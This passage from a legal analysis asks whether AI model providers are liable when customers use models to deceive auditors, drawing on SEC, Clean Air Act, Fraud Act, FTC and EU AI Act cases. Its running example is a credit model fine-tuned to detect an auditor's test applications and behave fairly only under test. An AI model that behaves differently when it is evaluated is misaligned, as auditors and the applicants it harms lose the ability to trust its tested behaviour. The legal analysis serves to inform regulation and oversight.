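The SEC also took action against two executives. One was Wallace Haislip, the finance chief, who neither drafted nor signed the contracts. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Wallace G. Haislip* (2006), he repeatedly told his staff to ask Adelphia for proof of the marketing. Adelphia sent nothing credible, and he approved a payment of $26.2 million anyway. He accepted an order not to cause further violations, again without admitting the findings, and paid no penalty under it.

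Motorola's executives had asked for reassurance before signing too. They wanted a letter from Adelphia's lawyers confirming that the deal wouldn't break the rules on cable prices, but they accepted a short one from an Adelphia finance executive, who didn't mention whether any lawyer had seen it and was later implicated in the fraud. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Motorola, Inc* (2007), Motorola also used Adelphia's request to sell the company boxes it didn't need. Motorola asked for an order of 100,000 before it signed, and a few months later it insisted on another 150,000 and offered credits to offset the cost of storing them. Motorola, too, admitted nothing, but it paid $25 million, of which $18 million was disgorgement (the surrender of gains from a wrong) and $7 million was interest.

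AI providers commonly require customers to promise that their use is lawful. Motorola's letter suggests that such a promise is worth little when the supplier has reason to doubt it. Haislip's questions were better because he asked for something that Adelphia could have produced if it had been honest. But the questions also created a record that he had asked, received no good answer and paid. A provider that questions a lender about suspicious training data needs to be ready to stop work if the answer is poor.

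The SEC used a different legal basis against Motorola than against Scientific-Atlanta. It found that Motorola was "a cause" of Adelphia's violations, which requires only an act or omission that the supplier "knew or should have known" would contribute to them. Carelessness is enough when the customer's violation doesn't require intent, as with filing inaccurate reports. This standard is much lower than the one for accomplice liability, which normally requires knowing help.

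In theory the SEC could use this route against an AI provider whose customer files false accounts. It would have to show what a careful provider would have noticed. On that point, the Motorola case is a poor comparison for an ordinary prompt, because Motorola's executives considered one peculiar deal for seven months, while probably nobody at the provider reads the prompt. The comparison is much better if the provider's engineers spend months building a reporting system for the customer. In either case, disgorgement might not deter a provider much, since its gain may be no more than what the customer paid to use the model.

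Like the SEC, the bankrupt Adelphia took action against Motorola, suing it for helping Adelphia's founding family falsify the accounts. The two companies settled, according to Next TV's *Adelphia Fully Settles Motorola Lawsuit*. So the company that had committed the fraud, or at least its estate, got further against Motorola than Charter's shareholders did. But a settlement sets no precedent, and American courts often refuse to let a wrongdoer sue its own accomplice, so a bankrupt lender's estate couldn't count on the same result against a model provider.

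### The false letters for US Foodservice

Auditors often check a company's figures by asking its customers and suppliers to confirm in writing what they owe or are owed. Auditors trust these confirmations more than the company's own records because they come from outside the company.

US Foodservice, a food distributor owned by the Dutch group Royal Ahold, earned much of its profit from payments its suppliers made to promote their products. It overstated these payments by at least $700 million for 2001 and 2002. To hide this, its staff asked the suppliers to confirm false figures to its auditor, Deloitte.

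According to the SEC's *Complaint* against four of the people who signed, US Foodservice wrote each letter and filled in the numbers. The supplier's representative signed below a statement that the information was correct, then sent the letter straight to Deloitte. Some signers wanted a private "side letter" first, to protect themselves. The owner of Koch Poultry allegedly confirmed that his company owed $3,184,275 on the same day that he obtained a side letter in which US Foodservice put the debt at $68,075.97. That side letter also listed some of the false figures beside the real ones. A manager at another supplier, Hunt-Wesson, allegedly wrote a side letter denying any debt, and a day later confirmed to Deloitte that the company owed almost $4.5 million.

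The SEC (2005) announced the first nine cases against these people on 13 January 2005, and five settled immediately for $25,000 each. All nine also agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, according to *Nine Will Plead in Ahold Fraud Probe* (2005). In November the SEC (2005) charged seven more, who each agreed to pay $25,000 and faced criminal charges of conspiring to falsify books and records. The SEC (2007) charged thirteen more in January 2007, bringing the total to 30 by its count. The SEC (2013) reported that the owner of Koch Poultry did not settle until March 2013, when he also agreed to pay $25,000 without admitting anything.

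All 30 were individuals who worked for suppliers or acted as their agents. The penalties were small compared with the fraud, but a criminal conviction is serious for a sales representative who signed a letter to please a large customer. One allegedly had no authority from his employer to sign such letters.

The side letters made these cases unusually easy to prove. Each person knew what his own company owed, which was why the auditor had asked him. A model provider ordinarily doesn't know such details about a lender's loans. However, a lender might accidentally reveal the true figures by pasting them into a prompt that asks for a letter containing different ones. That prompt would be much like a side letter, except that perhaps no employee of the provider has read it.

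### The rule against misleading an auditor

In the United States, Rule 13b2-2 prohibits deceiving a company's financial auditor. Its older part forbids a company's officers and directors to make materially false statements to the auditor, or to make their statements misleading by leaving out facts. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the SEC to go further, and the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) added a second part.

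The newer part bars officers, directors and "any other person acting under the direction thereof" from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor if they knew or should have known that this could make the company's financial statements materially misleading. It applies even if the attempt fails. FindLaw's copy of the rule, current to January 2025, has almost the same wording as the 2003 version.

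The SEC reads "direction" more broadly than supervision. Its examples include customers, vendors and creditors who give an auditor false confirmations at an officer's direction, or who enter into side agreements that help the company mislead the auditor. The term can also cover lawyers and other advisers. Several banks and accounting firms objected that this would make outsiders afraid to talk to auditors, especially because carelessness could be enough to make them liable. The SEC answered that it had brought such cases against careless outsiders for years, and that it wouldn't punish honest and reasonable mistakes.

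Some commenters also thought the SEC had gone beyond the statute, which prohibits misleading an auditor "for the purpose of" making the accounts misleading. The SEC defended its lower standard partly because only the SEC can enforce the rule in civil cases, so investors can't sue under it.

The rule protects only independent accountants who audit or review financial statements that a company must file with the SEC. It would not apply to the lender in the running example, because the lender's auditor is looking for discrimination. It also doesn't cover certification bodies, safety evaluators, internal auditors or the accountants of most private companies.

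### Whose statement does the model write?

Suppose instead that the lender is a listed company that has exaggerated how much its borrowers owe. Its auditor writes to a large borrower to confirm the debt. The lender's finance chief intercepts the letter and asks a hosted model to draft a reply in the borrower's name, confirming the false figure.

The suppliers in the cases above all made false statements or took part in sham deals themselves. Whether a model's provider has done anything comparable depends partly on whose statement the model's reply is. In the US Foodservice case, the customer wrote the letters but the SEC pursued the people who signed them, which suggests that adopting a statement matters more than writing it. Adelphia likewise gave Motorola an agreement that already contained the false reason for the price increase, and once Motorola had signed it, the SEC treated that reason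 as Motorola's own false statement.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). It held that, under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The Court compared someone who helps prepare a statement to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech that belongs to the politician who gives it.

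By that test, the model's draft letter is nobody's statement to the auditor until the finance chief sends it. It then becomes his statement and, in practice, the lender's. It isn't really the borrower's, because the borrower knows nothing about it. If the borrower had agreed to sign, it would be the borrower's too, as in the US Foodservice cases. The statement is very unlikely to be the provider's, because the provider has no say in whether anyone sends the letter.

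The provider could still be liable in other ways. A speechwriter who knows that a speech is part of a fraud can be an accomplice. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court went further and held that a banker who knowingly emailed his boss's false statements to investors had committed fraud himself, although he wasn't legally their maker. Both kinds of liability require a guilty state of mind, and a customer's prompt doesn't give the provider one if nobody there has read it.

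Rule 13b2-2 is harder to dismiss, because its newer part prohibits any "action" to mislead an auditor, "directly or indirectly", and doesn't require the person to have made a statement. The SEC supported its broad reading of "direction" with a dictionary definition that includes explicit instruction, and a prompt is an explicit instruction. On a literal reading, a provider whose model follows the finance chief's prompt is acting under an officer's direction, and would be liable if it should have known what the letter was for. No court seems to have considered this argument. It is probably wrong for an automated service, because the finance chief has directed software, not the people who run it. The argument would be much stronger if he had given the same instruction to the provider's engineers.

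The lender could also give its auditor a chatbot, built on the provider's model, that answers questions about the loans. No employee would approve each answer, so the lender might argue that a false one isn't its statement. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and held the airline responsible for its chatbot misinforming a customer about fares. A lender that used a chatbot to answer its auditor's questions should likewise be responsible for the answers. A false answer would look more like the provider's own statement if the provider designed the service for audits, decided what it would report and sent the results to auditors under its own name.

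Providers will also receive confirmation requests. An auditor checking the lender's credit system might ask the provider which version of the model the lender used, when it was last fine-tuned, and whether the version under test was the one that assessed real applicants. The provider can check these things in its own records, just as Koch Poultry could check what it owed. If an account manager signs a false answer to keep the lender's business, the provider has made a false statement, no matter who drafted it.

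## Can supplying the tool be unlawful in itself?

Some laws prohibit making or selling a tool for deceiving inspectors, even if the seller had no part in any customer's fraud. Depending on the law, the authorities must still prove what the tool mainly does, what it was designed for, how the seller promoted it or what the seller knew. Two of these laws cover a single trade, so they are only analogies for most AI models. The UK's Fraud Act and American consumer protection law are broad enough to apply to a model directly.

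### Parts that defeat emission controls

Since 1990 the US Clean Air Act has banned the sale of parts that defeat a vehicle's pollution controls. (Bosch's consent judgments borrowed the ban's wording for part of their definition of a defeat device.) Under 42 U.S.C. 7522(a)(3)(B), nobody may make, sell, offer or install a part if three things are true:

1. The part is intended for use with a motor vehicle or its engine.
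2. "A principal effect" of the part is to bypass, defeat or disable an emission control.
3. The person "knows or should know" that someone is selling, installing or using the part for that purpose.

This is much harder on sellers than accomplice liability, because carelessness is enough and the government needn't connect the seller with any one driver.

The Second Circuit considered the meaning of these words in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a vehicle, along with a phone app and an online service. Drivers used them to install "tunes", software that reprograms the vehicle's computers. Other people wrote the tunes with free software from EZ Lynk and stored them on its servers. Many were "delete tunes", which turn off emission controls. This arrangement was much like a fine-tuning service, where the company provides the means of altering a product and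 stores the results, but outsiders decide what the alterations do.

EZ Lynk argued that its system had no effect on emissions until somebody added a delete tune. The judges disagreed, because the system's effects include what happens when customers use it. They read "principal" to mean among the most important. Because the statute says "a" principal effect, a tool can have several, so one with many honest uses can still be illegal.

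The government had alleged that the system was widely used for deletion. In three months of 2017, its investigators found more than 50 advertisements, in over twenty states, for vehicles "deleted" with EZ Lynk. Sellers, including a repair business owned by an EZ Lynk founder, also bundled the system with delete tunes for $1,349 or more. The company's Facebook forum had hundreds of posts about deletion, but the government didn't allege what proportion of all posts these were. Its evidence showed that misuse was common, but not how common it was compared with honest use.

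Parts makers had raised this difficulty in 1987, when their trade association told Congress that its members couldn't judge whether tampering was a principal use of a part that also had legitimate uses. The association asked Congress to make parts makers liable only if they intended the tampering, but Congress didn't add that requirement.

The Second Circuit attributed the knowledge of fairly junior staff to EZ Lynk. The company's support team had allegedly helped drivers having trouble with delete tunes, and its representatives had "liked" and "loved" posts by happy customers. A model provider could acquire knowledge in the same way if a support engineer helped the lender fix a feature that recognises an auditor's test applications. If nobody at the provider had read the lender's messages, the government would have to rely on the words "should know".

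As in the 2017 Bosch order, the court decided only that the case could go ahead, not that EZ Lynk had broken the law.

The ban doesn't necessarily put the maker of a useful tool out of business. Legal Newsline's *United States reaches agreement with COBB Tuning Products* describes a settlement with COBB, which had made or sold over 90,000 illegal devices since 2015. COBB had to pay more than $2.9 million, about $32 a device, and remove the delete features from its software. But it could keep selling tuning products if California's regulator had found that they didn't raise emissions above the allowed levels.

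### eBay and Section 230

The government also tried to apply the ban to a marketplace. It sued eBay, alleging that the company had sold 343,011 parts for bypassing emission controls, as well as illegal pesticides and paint removers. According to Bloomberg Law's *EBay Beats Clean Air Suit Over Selling Polluting Car Parts* (2024), Judge Orelia Merchant ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected eBay. That section generally prevents an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

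A service loses this protection if it contributes "materially" to whatever makes the information unlawful. Merchant held that eBay hadn't done so, because the help it gave sellers with their listings was not a material contribution (Sidley's *EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay*). The government dropped its appeal in April 2025, so the ruling stands (Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay*).

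EZ Lynk had won in the trial court with the same defence. Four months after the eBay appeal ended, the appeals court denied it that defence because EZ Lynk had allegedly worked with two makers of delete tunes before it launched the system. It had begun testing the system with one of them about two years before the launch. The judges inferred that EZ Lynk had courted these companies to make sure their tunes would work with its product. eBay, by contrast, had provided general help to anyone with something to sell.

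Section 230 would be a doubtful defence for a provider whose model writes a false letter, because the model composes the text and the customer may have supplied only a sentence or two of instructions. A website that hosts models altered by other people looks much more like eBay, but the Second Circuit left open whether software is "information" under the statute, while noting that two other appeals courts had treated it that way. A fine-tuning service is in between, because the customer provides the training examples but the provider's computers turn them into a working model.

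The Section 230 defence also doesn't apply to federal criminal charges, so it protected eBay only because the government had brought a civil case, as Goldman pointed out in *eBay Isn’t Liable for Merchants’ Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*.

### A ban with less enforcement

In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic devices. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) calls this an about-face after years of prosecutions. The department said it wanted to use its resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization". Guthrie reported for *The Trucker* that the department will still bring civil cases "when appropriate".

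The criminal cases relied on a different provision of the Act from the ban on parts, and lawyers disagree about whether that provision ever covered this conduct. According to CBS News, career EPA lawyers argued in an internal memo that the law requires diesel emissions software to be maintained, so tampering with it can be a crime. President Trump has since pardoned nine people with Clean Air Act convictions (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*).

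Civil enforcement has also weakened, though less than the publicity suggests. On 29 June 2026 Trump signed a "Freedom to Fix" memorandum that tells the EPA not to prioritise civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original configuration (Marquette, *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*, 2026). Deleting a pollution control takes a vehicle out of its original configuration, and a company that sells software for doing so isn't restoring its own vehicle. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the memorandum and the EPA's guidance add little to the existing rules.

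Dropping the EZ Lynk case probably mattered more for sellers. Both sides asked the court to dismiss it on 10 July 2026, after five years. Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026) notes that dropping the case left the ban in place and did not settle whether EZ Lynk had violated it.

Shortly before the case ended, the government demanded customer records from Apple, Google, Amazon and Walmart that could have identified more than 100,000 users, including owners who had never used the system to disable emission controls. EZ Lynk's lawyers objected that identifying every customer went far beyond what the government needed and threatened people's privacy. But a test based on a tool's principal effect requires some evidence of how people use the tool. For a hosted AI model, the best evidence would be the provider's records of its customers' prompts,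 and honest customers would object to the disclosure of those records on the same grounds.

### Tills that lose sales

A restaurant can evade tax by deleting some of its cash sales from the electronic till before an inspector sees the records. The software for doing this is called a *zapper* if it comes separately, for example on a memory stick, and *phantomware* if it is a hidden option in the till. The restaurant uses it to deceive inspectors with false records, much as the lender does when it prompts a hosted model.

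Many US states ban both kinds. Under Georgia's law, which is typical, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully sell, buy, install, transfer or possess software that falsifies a till's records, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The offender also owes the tax the state lost through fraudulent use of the software. The state must prove that the seller knew what the product was, but not that the seller helped with a particular false tax return.

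The ban on phantomware is relevant to general-purpose products because it covers a hidden option inside a till, even though the till itself has an obvious lawful use. A legislature can therefore prohibit one feature without deciding whether the whole product is used mainly for lawful purposes.

Since 2022, the UK tax authority has been able to fine anyone up to £50,000 for making, supplying or promoting a tool that suppresses electronic sales records. Businesses also face penalties for merely possessing one. These are civil penalties, which are easier to impose than a criminal conviction is to obtain, and they can apply to promoters who wrote none of the software.

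John Yin, who sold till software to restaurants around Seattle, was one of the first American vendors to face prosecution. The restaurants used the software to hide sales and avoid about $3.4 million in tax. Yin pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiring to defraud the government, and in 2017 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to repay the lost tax. Federal prosecutors couldn't charge him under a state's ban on zappers, so they used general fraud offences that required proof of his own part in the scheme. He dealt with the restaurants directly, so his part was easier to prove than that of a company selling software to strangers online would be.

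### Articles for use in fraud

Section 7 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply an "article" knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used to commit or help commit fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. Programs and electronic data count as articles, so the files that make up an AI model almost certainly do too.

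The prosecution doesn't need to show that anyone used the article. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a person who makes devices that cause electricity meters to malfunction, hiding the customer's usage from the supplier. A credit model that detects an auditor's test applications works in a similar way, because it gives the auditor a genuine but incorrect reading.

Section 7 applies only to fraud, which means dishonesty aimed at gaining money or property or causing someone else to lose it. A lender that deceives its auditor to stay in business probably meets that test, but a company that fools a safety evaluator only to protect its reputation may not. The seller must also have the required knowledge or intent, so carelessness is not enough. To convict a company, prosecutors will usually need to show that one of its senior managers committed the offence. The support staff whose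 knowledge counted as EZ Lynk's under the Clean Air Act would not ordinarily be senior enough.

### The FTC's case against Rytr

Rytr, a small American company, sells an AI writing service that in 2024 included a tool for writing testimonials and reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of breaking section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC mainly argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Nobody accused Rytr of posting a fake review itself. Courts have accepted the "means and instrumentalities" theory for decades against businesses that equip others to mislead the public.

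The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool turned very little input into detailed, genuine-sounding reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a month. The FTC concluded that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. It also called the service unfair because the tool could produce many reviews regardless of their accuracy. Rytr settled in December 2024 and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

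Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had dissented. A year later, Ferguson was chairman, and the White House had told the FTC to review old orders that burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside, its first action under that policy, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* didn't reject the theory. It accepted that a supplier can be liable in at least three situations:

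- **Deceptive marketing material.** The supplier gives sellers material that they use to mislead consumers. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr did this, or even that a customer had actually created and used a false review.
- **An inherently deceptive product.** The original complaint had itself acknowledged an honest use for Rytr's tool, which was to produce a first draft that the user could edit.
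- **A customer the supplier has reason to suspect.** The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use the product to break section 5. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated a great many reviews, but the complaint didn't say that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using them to deceive.

Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the case would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. The new order repeated this argument and added that the complaint had no evidence of substantial consumer injury to support the unfairness claim.

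The FTC was right in 2025 about the gap in the evidence. Forbidding Rytr to offer any review-writing service was a severe remedy if nobody could show that a generated review had misled a customer. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't make up the details of a review and isn't sold as a review-writing service. Also, a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews in a month can't be describing his own purchases, which should have given Rytr a reason to ask what the reviews were for.

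Neither version went before a court, because Rytr agreed to the first order and then to its removal. A future FTC could revive the original case, perhaps with better evidence about what the customers did.

The theory fits the running example imperfectly because the lender deceives its auditor, not the public. But if the lender then advertises that its lending has passed an independent fairness audit, it also misleads consumers, and a provider that had reason to expect this could be liable. The FTC has no authority over banks under section 5, but it has authority over many other lenders.

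### Four tests and three products

| Law | What the tool must be | What the seller must know or intend | Where marketing comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act ban on parts | A vehicle part with defeating emission controls as a principal effect | Knows or should know of that use | Evidence of effect and knowledge |
| Typical US state law on sales suppression | Software, or a hidden feature, that falsifies till records | Knowingly and wilfully sells it | Evidence of knowledge |
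| Fraud Act 2006, section 7 | Any article, including software | Knows it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intends that use | An offer to supply can be the offence |
| FTC's means and instrumentalities | Deceptive marketing material, an inherently deceptive product, or an ordinary product in the wrong hands | For an ordinary product, knows or has reason to know what the customer will do | Supplying deceptive material is one route to liability |

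A general-purpose model would pass all of these tests in ordinary circumstances. Nobody designed it for fraud, and deceiving auditors is a tiny part of what people do with it. The test of principal effect favours very popular tools. If 10,000 of a model's 100 million users deceive auditors with it, no court would call that a principal effect, because it is only one user in 10,000. If 500 of a specialised product's 1,000 users do the same, its seller is at serious legal risk, even though the general-purpose model has helped twenty times as many users deceive auditors.

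A firm is in a quite different position if it fine-tunes a model to treat an auditor's test applications better than real ones, then sells it to lenders as a way to pass fairness audits. It has knowingly adapted an article for fraud, so section 7 fits well. The FTC could call the product inherently deceptive. The Clean Air Act doesn't cover loans, but a law with the same structure would easily cover the seller. The advertisement alone wouldn't prove much, since honest compliance software also promises to help with audits. The case against this product is that it gets lenders through the audit without making their lending any fairer.

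The company that supplied the original model to that firm would probably not be liable. In the EZ Lynk case, the trial court dismissed the claim against Prestige, a related company that had sold only the plug-in device, because the device couldn't defeat emission controls by itself. The government didn't appeal that point.

A fine-tuning service is the hardest of the three to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as the tool. Deceiving auditors isn't one of the principal effects of the service as a whole, which thousands of customers use for honest work, but it may be the main effect of the lender's alteration to the model. The Second Circuit looked at EZ Lynk's whole system, including other people's tunes, and this counted against the company because so many of those tunes were illegal. The same approach would help most fine-tuning providers. A prosecutor would do better to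 focus on the altered model, especially if the provider keeps running it after its staff learn what it is for.

### What would bring a general-purpose tool within these laws

General-purpose tools are usually lawful because a ban would take them away from honest users too, and because their makers don't know what each customer is doing. A provider can lose both advantages by adding a feature for getting through inspections, promoting it to firms worried about failing one, or recruiting specialists in evading audits to build on its service, as EZ Lynk allegedly did with makers of delete tunes. The model's many other uses would then help the provider much less, just as a till's ordinary functions don't excuse its phantomware.

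A legislature could also write a ban that covers audits in general. It might prohibit supplying any model or feature if a principal effect is to make a system behave differently when an auditor tests it, and the supplier knows or should know this. That would fill the gap left by laws that protect only exhaust tests and tax records. But the ban would need careful exceptions. A lender has a good reason to recognise test applications, because otherwise it might send money to a borrower who doesn't exist. The law would have to let the lender treat a test application differently, but only after deciding it as it would a real one. Researchers would also need an exception, because they build models that misbehave only outside tests in order to learn how to detect them.

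Such a ban would apply to the seller of the audit-passing model and sometimes to a fine-tuning service. It would do little about a hosted model that writes a false letter, because the model does not change during a test. A simpler rule would require suppliers to document any feature that recognises tests, whatever its purpose, as California required of Bosch, and to give the documentation to the auditor.

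## What does AI law require of providers?

Most of the laws discussed so far are older than language models, and courts would have to interpret them broadly to apply them to a model provider. The EU and several US states have since passed laws specifically about AI, but none of these makes a model provider responsible for a customer's lie to an auditor. They do determine who counts as the provider after somebody alters a model, what the firms in a value chain must tell one another, and what penalties a firm faces for giving the authorities false information.

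The EU's AI Act is the most detailed AI law. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July.

### Two sets of duties, two timetables

The Act has separate duties for AI models and AI systems. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe systems as the interfaces people interact with and models as the mathematical objects behind them. A company that trains a general-purpose model has model duties, while a lender that builds a credit-scoring system on that model has system duties. The lender's duties are heavy because the Act lists credit scoring as a *high-risk* use.

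Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a university's copy of a Commission notice. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. According to the preamble to the amending law, on EUR-Lex, the reasons were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The postponed duties include those in Article 25, which divides responsibility along the value chain.

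A lender that lawfully puts its credit system into service before December 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly after that date, in which case all the requirements apply. Adding a feature that recognises an auditor's test applications could well count as such a change, so a lender that wanted to cheat would have an incentive to add it before the deadline.

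### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official online text, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

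A company can easily become a provider in the third way without meaning to. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates. The employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if somebody checks the results by hand. The same would happen to a lender that asked a chatbot to rank loan applications.

A lender that builds its own credit system on another company's model is already that system's provider. Article 25 matters more if the lender bought a finished credit-scoring system from a specialist vendor and then altered it to fool the auditor. The lender's status as provider then depends on whether the alteration was substantial.

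The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a modification as substantial if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements), and it must either affect the system's compliance or change its intended purpose.

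It would be a poor argument for a lender to say that its system already treated one group unfairly, and that the new feature changed only what happened under test and so left the system no less compliant. The requirements include technical documentation that gives authorities clear and comprehensive information about the system, and a concealed test detector makes that documentation wrong. The definition also depends on whether the system actually complies, and the lender has changed only its apparent compliance.

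The lender would therefore probably replace the vendor as the provider of the altered system, so the lender's fraud would in effect relieve the vendor of its duties for that system.

Before the alteration, the vendor, as the provider of a high-risk system, had to assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. A vendor of credit software could foresee that some lenders would like to hide discrimination, and it might respond by recording every change a customer makes. The company that trained the underlying model doesn't have this duty unless it also provides the high-risk system.

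### What the first provider still owes

The first provider must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the Omnibus, this can include providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and technical access for testing and validation. The duty does not apply if the first provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of service may be enough to do this.

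These duties suit a business that wants to comply but lacks the information to do so. Reed and colleagues explain that businesses commonly lack it because suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, or don't realise they have created a risk. But in audit deception, the customer already has the important information and is hiding it. The first provider may have to give a dishonest lender documents and test access that would be very useful to the lender's auditor, but Article 25 doesn't require it to give the auditor anything.

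Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any outside firm that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to this list, which makes clear that a model provider can be one of these suppliers.

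In the running example, the fine-tuning service and any provider whose engineers adapted the credit model would each need such an agreement with the lender. The provider of the hosted model that only writes letters to the auditor would not, because that model isn't part of the credit system. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Taken literally, a provider that publishes its model files must therefore have a written agreement even with a lender it doesn't know about. The licence that comes with the files might count as one, but the text leaves this unclear.

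The article doesn't require the agreement to mention auditors. The parties could agree that the lender won't add hidden test detection, or that the supplier may answer an auditor's questions directly, but a lender planning to deceive its auditor is unlikely to suggest either. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for some of these contracts, and such clauses would fit well there.

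A supplier that ignores its duties to cooperate and to make a written agreement now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* marks these duties as a new entry in the list of offences that carry this fine. An authority could therefore fine a model provider for giving a dishonest lender too little help, but not for the lender's dishonesty.

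The manufacturer of a regulated product, such as a medical device, counts as the provider of any high-risk AI safety component sold under its name. A manufacturer that deceives a certification body about such a component is therefore itself responsible for that component. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI in factory machinery to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

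### What model providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the main duties of model providers. A provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give businesses that build systems on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and cooperate with the authorities.

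Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and other details public, don't have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs).

Article 55 adds duties for these largest models. According to Hacker and Holweg, providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against intruders, report serious incidents and test the model, including by simulated attack. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities, affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale along the value chain. One lender deceiving one auditor falls far short of this definition. Thousands of companies using a model to fabricate safety records might meet it, though nobody seems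 to have tested the idea.

The duty to report serious incidents comes closer. An incident is serious under the Act if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and unlawful discrimination is such a breach. If the provider of one of the largest models discovered that the lender's fine-tuned version was discriminating against real applicants, it might therefore have to tell the AI Office. This duty depends on harm to the applicants, so if the lender had lied to its auditor but its loans were fair, the provider would have no serious incident to report.

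Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while its Code of Practice calls for extensive measures to prevent it. Model providers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they meet their duties. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk, including the use of a model to deceive "high-stakes decision-makers", who could conceivably include auditors. But that part of the Code is meant for the largest models and for systemic risks, so a provider probably wouldn't breach it by overlooking a false letter about loans.

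### A third of the original training compute

A customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model might become a model provider too. The Act's articles don't specify when this happens. The preamble suggests only that the customer's duties should then be limited to the modification, for example to adding information about the new training data to the existing documentation.

The Commission tried to settle the question in guidelines published in July 2025. A business that modifies a model becomes a model provider under these guidelines if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power, or *compute*, used to train the original. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

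Fine-tuning a model to deceive an auditor would normally fall far below this threshold. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

- **Original training:** 6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.
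- **The Commission's threshold:** one third of that, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.
- **The lender's fine-tuning:** 10,000 example applications of 1,000 tokens each, which the model goes through three times, make 3 × 10⁷ tokens. 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The lender has used about 0.0002% of the original compute. To reach the threshold, it would need roughly 167,000 times as much training, or about 1.7 billion example applications. The size of the model cancels out, so only the number of tokens matters.

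If a business can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute one of two fixed figures. The lower is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which is more than 1,800 times what the lender used.

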